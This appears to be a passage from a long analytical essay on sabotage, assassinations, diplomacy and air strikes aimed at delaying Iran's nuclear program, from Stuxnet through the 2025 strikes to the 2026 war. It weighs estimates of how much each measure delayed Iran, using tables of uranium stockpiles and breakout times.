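Barzashka's point about timing has held up better. Iran wasn't making weapons-grade uranium in 2009 or 2010. If it had been, she argued in a passage that Firstpost quotes, a cyberattack could have given valuable time to deal with the threat by other means. Stuxnet used up a rare opportunity when a delay of some months was worth little. The counterargument is that nobody could count on the software being in place, undetected and still suited to the plant's equipment in a real emergency.

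The simple model of delay is also inconclusive, because Iran seems to have been hedging. Delaying its capacity to make a bomb by a year matters only if the government later decides to build one, and by then it may have caught up. But American officials told Sanger that the operation was partly meant to convince Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. If Stuxnet helped do that, it postponed a war, an effect the IAEA's counts would not show.

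### Why the designers chose slow wear

Langner thinks the attackers, who controlled the plant's protection system, could have caused much greater destruction but chose not to. Instead they shortened the lives of the centrifuges and left the engineers trying to work out why the machines were failing.

He explains this partly by Iran's spare machines. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Destroying every working machine at once would have set Iran back no more than the two years he estimates for Stuxnet. He compares this to a 1981 earthquake in Pakistan that destroyed 4,000 centrifuges but did not stop the country from getting the bomb. Iran would also have known immediately that it was under attack if its machines had been destroyed suddenly.

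Slow failure also helped the saboteurs by wasting the engineers' time. The engineers would look for faults in their own work, and their superiors would question their competence. Langner notes that Pakistan went from nothing to low-enriched uranium in about two years, while Iran needed more than ten, despite having more money and Khan's help. Most of those years came before Stuxnet, so the comparison mainly shows how troubled the program already was.

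His estimate of a two-year delay is much higher than the figures from Natanz alone would support. The plant's output never fell for long, and by November 2010 Iran had about 1,000 more centrifuges enriching than in August. He may be counting lost confidence and postponed expansion as well as broken machines. Langner did not consider the delay the most important result, and he suggested that by 2009 the attackers had become more interested in showing what such a weapon could do.

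### What it cost, and who could afford it

*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, argues that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that the difficulty of planning an attack like Stuxnet makes offence harder and defence easier than people assume. Many commentators took Stuxnet as proof that cyberattacks help weak states against strong ones, since software is cheap and a laptop can reach targets anywhere. The Cato Institute quotes Lindsay's conclusion that Stuxnet at best temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment.

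Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) found that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend itself and recover. But she also estimated that each side valued the outcome at roughly a hundred times what it spent, so the leaders probably gave little weight to the costs. Attackers who expect to spend more than the defender may therefore go ahead anyway, if they can afford it and care enough about the result.

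Langner, by contrast, calls digital weapons "dirt cheap" and says that an attacker does not need a state's resources to damage industrial plants. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing Stuxnet with different things, since it was cheap compared with an air campaign but expensive compared with Iran's countermeasures. Langner is also considering attackers who would use its general method on easier targets, while Lindsay and Slayton are considering guarded plants like Natanz, where most of the effort goes into learning about the specific plant.

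The attackers had a very large advantage at Natanz. Iran could not stop Stuxnet, did not understand what was happening for at least two years, and had no comparable way to sabotage American or Israeli nuclear plants. Even so, the attackers destroyed only about a ninth of the centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of new machines arriving at the plant despite sanctions that barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment abroad.

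Iran did respond. American officials blamed it for attacks that disrupted American banks' websites in 2012 and 2013, and for one in August 2012 that wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. The damage to the United States was small and, as in the plans against China and North Korea, some of the retaliation fell on a friend of the United States.

### The software that lied about bombs

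In 2026 researchers described a second sabotage program, Fast16, written in 2005 while Stuxnet was under development. Symantec's *Fast16* found that it tampered with computer simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. It gave engineers false results suggesting that the explosives had not squeezed the uranium core hard enough, so they would have spent time correcting a design that might have been sound.

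Another security company, SentinelOne, had found a copy in 2019 but did not decipher it until 2026. A leaked file from the US National Security Agency mentioned the program, which suggests that the United States or an ally wrote and used it. Albright thinks that Iran was the target, because of the timing and the focus on uranium, although he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Nobody has shown whether the software delayed anything. A delay would be hard to detect, because inspectors cannot count engineers' wasted months as they can count the gaps left by broken centrifuges.

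If Iran was the target, there may have been little weapons work for Fast16 to sabotage. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, but Israeli and German agencies believed the work had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations in place of explosive tests, which would have made false results more damaging.

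Learning about either program also made Iranian engineers distrust their equipment. After 2010, any malfunction at Natanz might have been sabotage. Zetter suggests that the news about Fast16 will have a similar effect. This suspicion slows normal work but makes further sabotage easier to notice.

### The killings of 2010–2012

While Stuxnet was active, assassins began killing Iranian scientists in Tehran. A bomb killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in January 2010. On 29 November 2010, bombs killed the nuclear physicist Majid Shahriari and injured Fereydoon Abbasi. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad dead in July 2011, and in January 2012 another bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked on purchasing for Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The United States denied involvement, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied a role.

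It is hard to find any effect of the assassinations on enrichment. The number of centrifuges enriching at Natanz more than doubled between August 2010 and August 2012. Iran made Abbasi head of its Atomic Energy Organization less than three months after the attempt on his life. Killing experts in weapon design may have hurt the program more than killing a purchasing manager did, but if Iran was doing little weapons work at the time, the loss would appear only when it tried to resume that work.

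Iran first enriched uranium beyond 5% in the same period, but the killings do not explain this step. In February 2010 it began enriching to 20%, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran after talks on a fuel exchange had failed. It later moved most of this work to Fordow, a site inside a mountain, where enrichment began in early January 2012, days before Ahmadi Roshan's death. Iran had started building Fordow before Stuxnet did any visible damage, so it was already preparing for air strikes.

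In February 2012 bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in New Delhi and Tbilisi, and the wife of one diplomat was among the injured. Israel blamed Iran and treated the attacks as revenge. They did far less harm than a war would have, and Israel evidently found that level of retaliation acceptable.

### The agreement of 2015

Zero Day reports that the people behind Stuxnet wanted to buy time for negotiations. Negotiations did lead to an agreement, though oil sanctions probably did much more than broken centrifuges to produce it. Iran reached an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in November 2013, and a full agreement in July 2015. It had carried out its main steps under the full agreement by January 2016.

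The agreement cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and allowed 5,060 of those to enrich uranium. Iran removed nearly 13,000 machines, about 13 times as many as Stuxnet had destroyed. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and poured concrete into the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium. Inspectors could monitor both the enrichment plants and the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

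The table gives the agreement's effect and what became of it. The weights are for uranium hexafluoride.

| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 20% (until January 2014) | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | about 10 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes | almost 10 tonnes |
| Breakout time (American estimates) | 2 to 3 months | a year or more | 1 to 2 weeks |

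The negotiators chose the limits to produce the one-year breakout time, so that other governments would have time to respond. Inspections helped meet the earlier condition for keeping a program halted by cutting the time needed to detect a violation to days or weeks, and the limits helped by lengthening the time Iran would need to finish. Sabotage lengthened that time much less, and it gave the attackers no right to inspect the results.

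The agreement had serious weaknesses, which critics pointed out at the time. Iran stored most of the removed centrifuges instead of destroying them. The limit on the number of installed centrifuges was to last ten years and the limits on enrichment and stockpile were to last fifteen, and President Barack Obama conceded that breakout time could shrink almost to nothing once they expired. Sanctions relief also gave Iran money it could spend on missiles or allied militias. If everyone had kept to the terms, the limit on centrifuges would have begun to loosen in early 2026, and Iran could not have enriched uranium beyond 3.67% until 2031.

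### After the United States left

In January 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of documents on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. Yossi Cohen, who headed Mossad from 2016 to 2021, planned the theft, according to *The Shadow War on Iran*, an opinion article in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed that draws on his 2025 memoir. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu used the documents that April to argue that Iran had lied. Eight days later President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement and brought back the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran in compliance.

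Iran stayed within the limits for about a year. In July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile limit and enriched to 4.5%, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. These breaches came before the next round of sabotage, so the explosions did not cause them. Iran probably wanted to make the other signatories compensate it for lost trade.

On 2 July 2020 an explosion destroyed much of a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, which enrich several times faster than the IR-1. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization admitted that this could slow their production in the medium term. A few months later it said it was building a replacement inside the mountains near Natanz. This is the best example of sabotage as a delay, because Iran itself said it might lose time, but it also led Iran to build a workshop that would be harder to destroy.

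The attackers had got in through Iran's suppliers. Mohammad Javad Zarif, a former foreign minister, said in January 2025 that the Atomic Energy Organization had bought a centrifuge platform with explosives inside it. He said sanctions had given Israel this opening by forcing Iran to buy through middlemen instead of directly from manufacturers. Euronews' *Javad Zarif Admits* (2025) called this the first such admission by a senior Iranian official, and noted that Cohen had acknowledged his agents were behind the 2020 and 2021 explosions.

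In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's old weapons program, was shot dead on a road east of Tehran. Within days parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and threatening to restrict inspectors. Lawmakers had discussed the law before the killing, and President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed it, but the killing made it very hard to resist. Iran began enriching to 20% again on 4 January 2021, and the next month it ended the wider access that inspectors had under the 2015 nuclear agreement.

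On 11 April 2021, five days after talks began in Vienna on restoring the agreement, an explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment halls at Natanz. In Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, Albright said the loss of both main and backup power was probably meant to wreck the centrifuges, which shake themselves apart unless they slow down gradually. Intelligence officials told *The New York Times* that restoring production could take at least nine months.

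Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its most provocative step. It began within the week, in a separate above-ground pilot plant that the blackout had not affected.

### How close 60% is to a bomb

Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, because the number of other uranium atoms left to remove for each atom of uranium-235 falls quickly as enrichment rises.

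| Enrichment | Atoms of uranium for each atom of uranium-235 | Atoms removed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | |
| 4% | 25 | 115 |
| 20% | 5 | 20 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.6 |

By this crude count, which ignores the uranium-235 lost along the way, a plant that has reached 60% has done more than 99% of the sorting. This is why a moderate number of centrifuges can finish the enrichment in a week or two, and why breakout time fell so far even though Iran's total stock was only about as large as before the agreement.

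Iran had no civilian need for uranium enriched to that level. It is uncertain whether Iran would have taken this step without the blackout. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had already said in February 2021 that Iran might enrich to 60%, and Iran also wanted a stronger bargaining position in Vienna. But the timing was probably not a coincidence. At the least, the explosion gave Iran's leaders a reason to immediately take a step they had been holding in reserve.

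In the simple model, the attack on Natanz added to Iran's remaining work by breaking centrifuges, and Iran responded by increasing its effort. The attackers hoped to gain nine months, but that estimate was for making low-enriched uranium with old machines. Iran produced its first uranium enriched to 60% within days, and by November 2024 it held 182 kilograms. That was enough for four bombs if enriched further, since the IAEA estimates that one takes about 42 kilograms.

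Defenders of the campaign can fairly say that the stockpile grew because the agreement collapsed, and that Iran might have had even more uranium without the attacks on its plants. The 2020 explosion delayed its advanced centrifuges. Iran also still had no bomb in 2024, 17 years after Stuxnet. At least part of the reason was its own restraint, since by then it had been able for several years to produce the material for a bomb within weeks.

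Not every increase followed an attack. In December 2024, after the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to cooperate, Iran changed how it ran Fordow so that the plant could make more than 34 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium a month, most of a bomb's worth, instead of about 5. Fordow is under a mountain, and no saboteur was known to have damaged it.

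## The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Years of sabotage had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium, and on 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing the enrichment plants. Nine days later the United States joined in, using a bomb that Israel did not have and could not have carried. Together they wrecked most of Iran's known enrichment capacity. Most of the uranium Iran had already enriched to 60% probably survived, but after the attack inspectors could not check where it was.

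### Iran's program on the eve

IAEA inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June and at the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, so the agency knew a good deal about Iran's uranium when the attack began. The table gives its estimate for 13 June, from *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The estimate counts only uranium in the form of hexafluoride.

| Enriched up to | Stock (kg of uranium) | Change since mid-May (kg) |
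|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391 | +170 |
| 5% | 6,024 | +516 |
| 20% | 184 | −90 |
| 60% | 441 | +32 |

Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium were enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran was using up its 20% stock to make more, and had added about three quarters of a bomb's worth in four weeks. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% uranium, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

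Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 full-size cascades, spread over Fordow and two plants at Natanz. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Later that day Iran told the agency that it would install advanced centrifuges in six more cascades at Fordow and open a fourth plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the new plant on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing began.

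By the spring, American estimates of breakout time had fallen to about a week or less. Iran would then still have had to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon around it. Estimates of how long that would take ranged from months to years. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, notes that neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies had concluded in March that Iran was not building one.

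The attack was therefore preventive. Its supporters could reply that Iran was so close to making weapons-grade uranium that waiting for proof was dangerous. If Iran had started, other governments would have had perhaps a week to find out, agree on a response and strike. Inspectors were still visiting Fordow and might have detected this in time, but Israel did not want to rely on that.

### What Israel could do alone

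Israel's first attacks hit Natanz, missile launchers and military commanders. They also killed more than a dozen senior nuclear scientists, more than all earlier assassinations combined. Over the next few days Israel damaged buildings at Isfahan, the unfinished reactor at Arak and the nearby heavy-water plant. It also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that made centrifuge parts.

Israel had some success against underground targets at Natanz. On 19 June, three days before the American strike, the IAEA reported that satellite images showed signs of direct hits on the buried part of the pilot plant. The part above ground, where Iran had first enriched uranium to 60% in 2021, had been destroyed.

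Israel's bombs could not reach Fordow, which is inside a mountain. Israeli soldiers could have tried to enter on the ground, at much greater risk. Netanyahu said he wanted to "eliminate" Iran's nuclear program, and Davenport infers that he was trying to draw the United States into the war, since Israel could not eliminate the program alone. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Israel might have thought the attack worthwhile even if Fordow kept running.

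Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel for 12 days. Israel shot most of them down with American help, but some got through and killed about 30 people. After the American strike, Iran also fired missiles at Al-Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, but it warned Washington first, which limited the damage. Trump then announced a ceasefire. Both attackers could bear this response, partly because Israel had spent the first days of the war destroying Iranian missile launchers.

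### The American strike

Seven B-2 bombers flew 18 hours to Iran, refuelling in the air, while other B-2s flew out over the Pacific as a decoy. More than 125 American aircraft took part, including fighters that swept ahead of the bombers to deal with Iranian air defences. Early on 22 June, Iranian time, the bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s, 30,000-pound penetrating bombs that the United States had never before used in combat. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. The attacks on the three sites took 25 minutes. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iran's fighters did not take off and that he knew of no shots at the American aircraft (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2025).

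Twelve of the 14 big bombs went to Fordow, according to ABC News (2025). Together they weighed 360,000 pounds, about 11 times as much as the bombs Israel dropped on Osirak. Caine described the plan at a second briefing, which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon's specialists on buried targets, published as *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025). The planners aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete a few days earlier. The first bomb at each shaft knocked off the concrete. The next four were to go down the shaft at more than 1,000 feet per second and explode inside the plant, and the sixth was a backup. Caine said that all of them went where they were meant to go.

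Albright told PBS that his institute had matched the bomb holes to a shaft visible in old satellite pictures, taken before Iran covered the shaft. The bombs, the largest conventional type in the American arsenal, thus entered through a weak point in the mountain. The planners knew about it because someone had watched the Iranians build the shaft. By Caine's account, two DTRA officers had studied Fordow since 2009. They realized early on that the United States had no weapon that could destroy it, and they worked with industry to develop one, which took hundreds of test shots.

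The United States used cruise missiles against Isfahan because even the GBU-57 would probably not have reached the lower tunnels, which are deeper than Fordow. Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen, in *Early US intel assessment suggests strikes on Iran did not destroy nuclear*, attribute this to a source who knew the planning. According to another CNN report that Davenport cites, Caine told senators in a closed briefing that the United States could not destroy the deepest facilities there.

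The strikes allow a fairly clean comparison, because Israel and the United States attacked the same program in the same fortnight, and the most important difference between them was what their bombs could destroy.

| Site | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, underground halls | hit them with its own bombs | added two GBU-57s |
| Fordow, 250 to 300 feet down | could not reach the plant | 12 GBU-57s through ventilation shafts |
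| Isfahan tunnels, deeper than Fordow | could not reach them | could not reach them; hit buildings and tunnel entrances |

Israel could not have used the American bunker-buster even if it had borrowed one, because only the B-2 can drop it. The United States needed Israel less. Caine said the Americans took advantage of Israel's work over the previous week and a half, which had made the approach easier, but otherwise stayed out of the airspace Israel was using. They could probably have struck Fordow without that help, at somewhat higher risk.

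Iran's defense against the GBU-57 was a set of deep tunnels at Isfahan, which cost less than the bomb. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), Iran dug them about 20 years before the attack and told the IAEA at the time that it might store nuclear material there if someone bombed the country. The United States had spent 15 years learning to destroy Fordow, but the Isfahan tunnels were deeper and remained out of its reach.

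### Estimates of the delay

Trump said at once that the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), issued on 23 June and leaked by the next day, suggested that the strikes had set the nuclear program back only by months (Price and Jalonick, Associated Press, 2025, *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran's nuclear program only set back*; Washington Examiner, *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests*). The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected, correctly, that it was preliminary and low in confidence.

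Other agencies soon gave longer estimates. The CIA director's appeared in the agency's *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025). Israel's Atomic Energy Commission judged Fordow "inoperable" (quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hegseth*). In July, the Pentagon said the program had been degraded by up to two years (The New Arab, *Iranian nuclear program degraded by up to two years, Pentagon says*, 2025).

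| Date (2025) | Author | Estimate | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | DIA | a few months, less than six | Central Command's early damage assessment |
| about 24 June | Israeli officials | two years, if Iran could rebuild freely | effect of Israeli and American strikes combined |
| 25 June | CIA | years to rebuild several key facilities | new intelligence from a source with a good record |
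| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "many years" | none published |
| 29 June | Grossi, IAEA | enrichment again within "a matter of months" | severe damage, but Iran still had the skills and industry |
| 2 July | Pentagon | one to two years, "probably closer to two" | none published |

Nobody who made these estimates had been inside the bombed plants, as a DIA official noted when defending the agency's caution. Hegseth was defending his own operation. The DIA contradicted the president, so its estimate is less likely to be flattery, but it also wrote first and had the least information. On 22 June, Caine reported "extremely severe damage" at all three sites but said it was too early to tell what Iran still had. Four days later he left the assessment to the intelligence agencies.

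Bertrand and colleagues also point out that Israel had already claimed a two-year setback before the American bombers arrived. Taken literally, this would mean that wrecking Fordow added nothing to the delay, so "two years" was probably never a careful calculation.

Most of the disagreement, though, comes from answering different questions. Ratcliffe was talking about how long it would take to rebuild several destroyed plants, Grossi about how soon Iran could run some centrifuges again, and the Israeli commission about weapons. Rebuilding Natanz and Fordow could take years, but Iran needed neither for a first bomb if it still had its 60% uranium, a few centrifuges, a workshop for making uranium metal and people who could design a weapon.

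### What survived

The strikes did the most damage to the enrichment plants' buildings. By November 2025, the attacks were known to have completely destroyed one of the three working plants and at least badly damaged the others, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Early reports conflict about the centrifuges inside. One of Bertrand and colleagues' sources said that they were largely intact, while Grossi said that vibrations from the bombs had completely destroyed them. The White House's *Experts Agree* (2025) quotes Grossi's remark as proof of success. Grossi is more convincing because centrifuges are so delicate. His other remark, that enrichment could restart within months, was about what Iran could install elsewhere.

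Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium weighed about 650 kilograms as hexafluoride, so a few vehicles could have moved all of it. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Some of the uranium was at Fordow and Natanz, but Iran had moved much of it to Isfahan before the war. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Iran probably put part of the Isfahan uranium into the tunnels there when it expected an attack. Vice President JD Vance said the aim was to bury the material. Burying it would delay Iran only until it dug out an entrance. ThePrint reported that the IAEA and Western governments later came to believe that most of the 60% uranium was intact.

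Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the location of the uranium did not matter, because the attack had destroyed the plant at Isfahan that turned uranium gas into the metal needed for a bomb. That plant was part of an industrial complex, but a bomb needs only tens of kilograms of metal, which a smaller, hidden workshop could probably make. Losing the plant might delay Iran by months, but it is unlikely to stop Iran from building a bomb.

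**The spare centrifuges.** Iran did not need many machines to finish the enrichment. Engineers measure the effort of sorting isotopes in separative work units (SWU), which they calculate with the function

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)),

where x is the share of uranium-235. To make 25 kilograms of 90% uranium from 60% uranium, while leaving the waste at 20%, a plant needs 43.75 kilograms of feed and produces 18.75 kilograms of waste. The work is

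25 × V(0.9) + 18.75 × V(0.2) − 43.75 × V(0.6) ≈ 56 SWU.

An IR-6, one of Iran's advanced centrifuges, does roughly 5 SWU a year. A single cascade of 174 of them, the size Iran ran at Fordow, could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in three to four weeks, and two cascades could process the whole stockpile in about four months. A real plant would be somewhat slower, and Iran would first have to build it. But 174 machines are less than 1% of the centrifuges Iran had installed on 12 June.

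Nobody outside Iran knew whether it had that many centrifuges in reserve. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and in 2022 it removed the IAEA's remaining cameras. The agency said it would never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime. Israel hit the workshops, and Albright's group judged that the attacks had severely damaged Iran's ability to make new machines, according to Iran International. But any machines Iran had already built and stored elsewhere would have escaped damage.

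Killing more than a dozen senior scientists at once probably hurt weapon design more than any other part of the program, since only a few people would have worked on it. The extent of the damage depends on how far the work had got and whether the dead had trained successors, and no published evidence settles either point. The earlier killings had little visible effect, but they were spread over ten years, which gave colleagues time to take over.

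The estimates of years look about right for restoring Iran's enrichment industry, but the DIA's estimate of a few months might have been close for making a single bomb in secret with stored centrifuges and uranium from Isfahan. Without hidden centrifuges, a bomb would have taken much longer. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at the Middlebury Institute, told Bertrand and colleagues that the ceasefire came before Israel or the United States had destroyed several underground sites near Natanz, Isfahan and Parchin that Iran could use to start again quickly. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who had seen earlier versions of the American plan, said that it "was always known to be a temporary setback".

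The value of the delay also depended on how the attack affected Iran's decisions. Some members of parliament wanted to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but parliament took the milder step of suspending cooperation with the IAEA. By February 2026 there was no public sign that Iran had ordered a bomb. But its leaders now had a stronger reason to want one and much less reason to be open about it.

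### Losing sight of the uranium

The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June, and on 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law suspending cooperation with the agency. Under the agency's standards, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month. When the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) came out in September, they had not seen Iran's stockpile for more than two and a half months. The agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge", so returning inspectors could no longer trace the material from the last verified count and would have to work out from scratch what was missing.

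Iran and the IAEA negotiated over inspections for months. In August Iran offered to consider requests to visit undamaged sites case by case, and to report on the damaged ones later. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo that covered all declared sites. On 28 September the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 nuclear agreement had lifted came back into force. In November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

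Iran let inspectors into every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, except for a power plant in the early stages of construction. It never let them into the bombed ones. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were impossible while threats against it continued. Its position was partly reasonable, because Israel and the United States could have used a full report on where the uranium was to choose targets. But a government preparing to make a weapon would also have wanted this secrecy.

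The IAEA therefore had to rely on commercial satellite images. In a letter of 6 February it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there. It also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell repairs from salvage in the images. It did not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant was, although Iran said the attackers had hit it. In its report of 27 February the agency said it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching.

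The bombing had lengthened the time Iran would need to rebuild, but also made rebuilding harder to see. Before the attack, foreign governments could learn within days what was happening at Fordow. Afterwards they depended on satellites and their own spies. Israel's spies were evidently very good, since they had found the scientists and commanders it killed. But an intelligence service has to find a hidden workshop before it can watch it, and Iran now had strong reason to hide one.

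American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 February and again on 26 February, with Oman mediating and Grossi advising on inspections. The United States wanted Iran to end enrichment and hand over its 60% uranium. Iran resisted both demands, and the 26 February talks ended without a deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. An Omani official said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week. By then the United States had gathered a large fleet of ships and aircraft in the region.

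## The war on Iran since February 2026

The Geneva talks ended on 26 February 2026 without a deal, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their first strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The heavy bombing lasted 40 days. Over the next eight months the United States and Iran negotiated, signed a preliminary deal, resumed fighting and settled into a stalemate at sea. In early December an American blockade was restricting Iran's exports, Iran was attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and inspectors had not seen Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months.

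### Why the United States and Israel attacked again

Trump said the June 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants. In 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, used the same word in written testimony to a congressional committee and added that Iran had not tried to rebuild its ability to enrich since the strikes. Trump nevertheless said he had started the new war to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Most experts thought Iran was years away from one, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026).

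Rubio offered two other reasons. One was that Israel was about to attack Iran, which would have retaliated against American forces, so Washington had to act first. This resembles an argument for pre-emption, except that Iran would have been responding to an attack by Israel, an ally Washington could have tried to restrain.

Rubio's other reason was that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a conventional "shield" around its nuclear program. There is better evidence for this. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said that Iran had fully rebuilt its missile arsenal between the two wars, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. Iran was therefore recovering its ability to hit back much faster than its ability to enrich uranium. An attacker that expected to strike again had a reason to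 act before Iran's retaliation became harder to bear. But the same reasoning would justify an attack every time Iran rearmed, whether or not it was working on a bomb.

More bombing was also unlikely to eliminate the uranium enriched to 60% that remained after the 2025 strikes. Much of it was probably in the Isfahan tunnels, which American bombs could not reach. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report to its members that singled out Isfahan on 27 February, the day before the war. In Geneva, the United States had demanded this uranium. An attack could get it only by frightening Iran's leaders into giving it up, replacing them, or sending soldiers in.

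### Forty days of bombing

Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. In mid-March Israel killed two more top officials, according to Michigan Public's *War can't entirely eliminate Iran's nuclear program* (2026). Trump later said the war had "decapitated" Tehran, but Pezeshkian remained president and Araghchi foreign minister, and the government did not become more willing to compromise. In February it had resisted ending enrichment, and by December it also had seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz.

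The attackers did less to the nuclear sites than they had in 2025, at least as far as the IAEA could tell. On 2 March, Grossi told the agency's board that he had no indication that any nuclear facility had been hit (IAEA, 2026). Iran said that day that its enemies had attacked Natanz. On 3 March, the agency confirmed that bombs had struck the entrances to the underground enrichment plant there (Malay Mail, *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant were bombed*, 2026). The Israeli military denied striking the area. Israel's Kan news, citing unnamed sources, reported that the United States had used bunker-busting bombs (Nuclear Engineering International).

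On 4 March the IAEA saw no damage to buildings that held nuclear material, according to AFP's *UN watchdog says no damage to Iran sites housing nuclear material* (2026). On 18 March something destroyed a structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor at Bushehr, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*. On 27 March an attack put the heavy-water plant at Khondab, near Arak, out of operation. Iran reported another attack that day on its plant at Ardakan, which makes yellowcake, the uranium concentrate that is the starting material for enrichment.

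These strikes probably added little to the time Iran would need for a first bomb. Natanz was already wrecked, and if Gabbard was right, Iran had not begun to repair it. Iran doesn't need new yellowcake, because it has tonnes of enriched uranium, and a bomb made from that uranium requires no heavy water. Losing the yellowcake and heavy water plants would matter more if Iran wanted to start again from ore or build a plutonium reactor, but either would take years anyway.

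### Negotiations, a deal and a blockade

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Gulf's oil, on 2 March. The United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran on 13 April, according to National Herald's *Iran's navy chief signals action against US naval blockade*. Peace talks were already under way. Grossi warned that without inspectors the two governments would have only "an illusion of an agreement" (Euronews, 2026).

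The talks faltered in June. The United States launched a new wave of strikes, and on 11 June Iran's military command said it would fire on any ship in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Straits Times' *Iran announces Strait of Hormuz closure after US launches new strikes* (2026). Soon afterwards the two governments signed a preliminary deal to end the war, and Iran pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. The deal left the future of the nuclear program to later negotiations. Grossi said the pledge would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

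The deal held for about a month at most, and fighting resumed in early July. On 14 July Trump reimposed the blockade and threatened to bomb power plants and bridges unless Iran returned to the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets* (2026). *US-Iran war* (Hilotin and Vasundharadevi, 2026) reported that by 24 July American aircraft had struck Iran 13 nights in a row.

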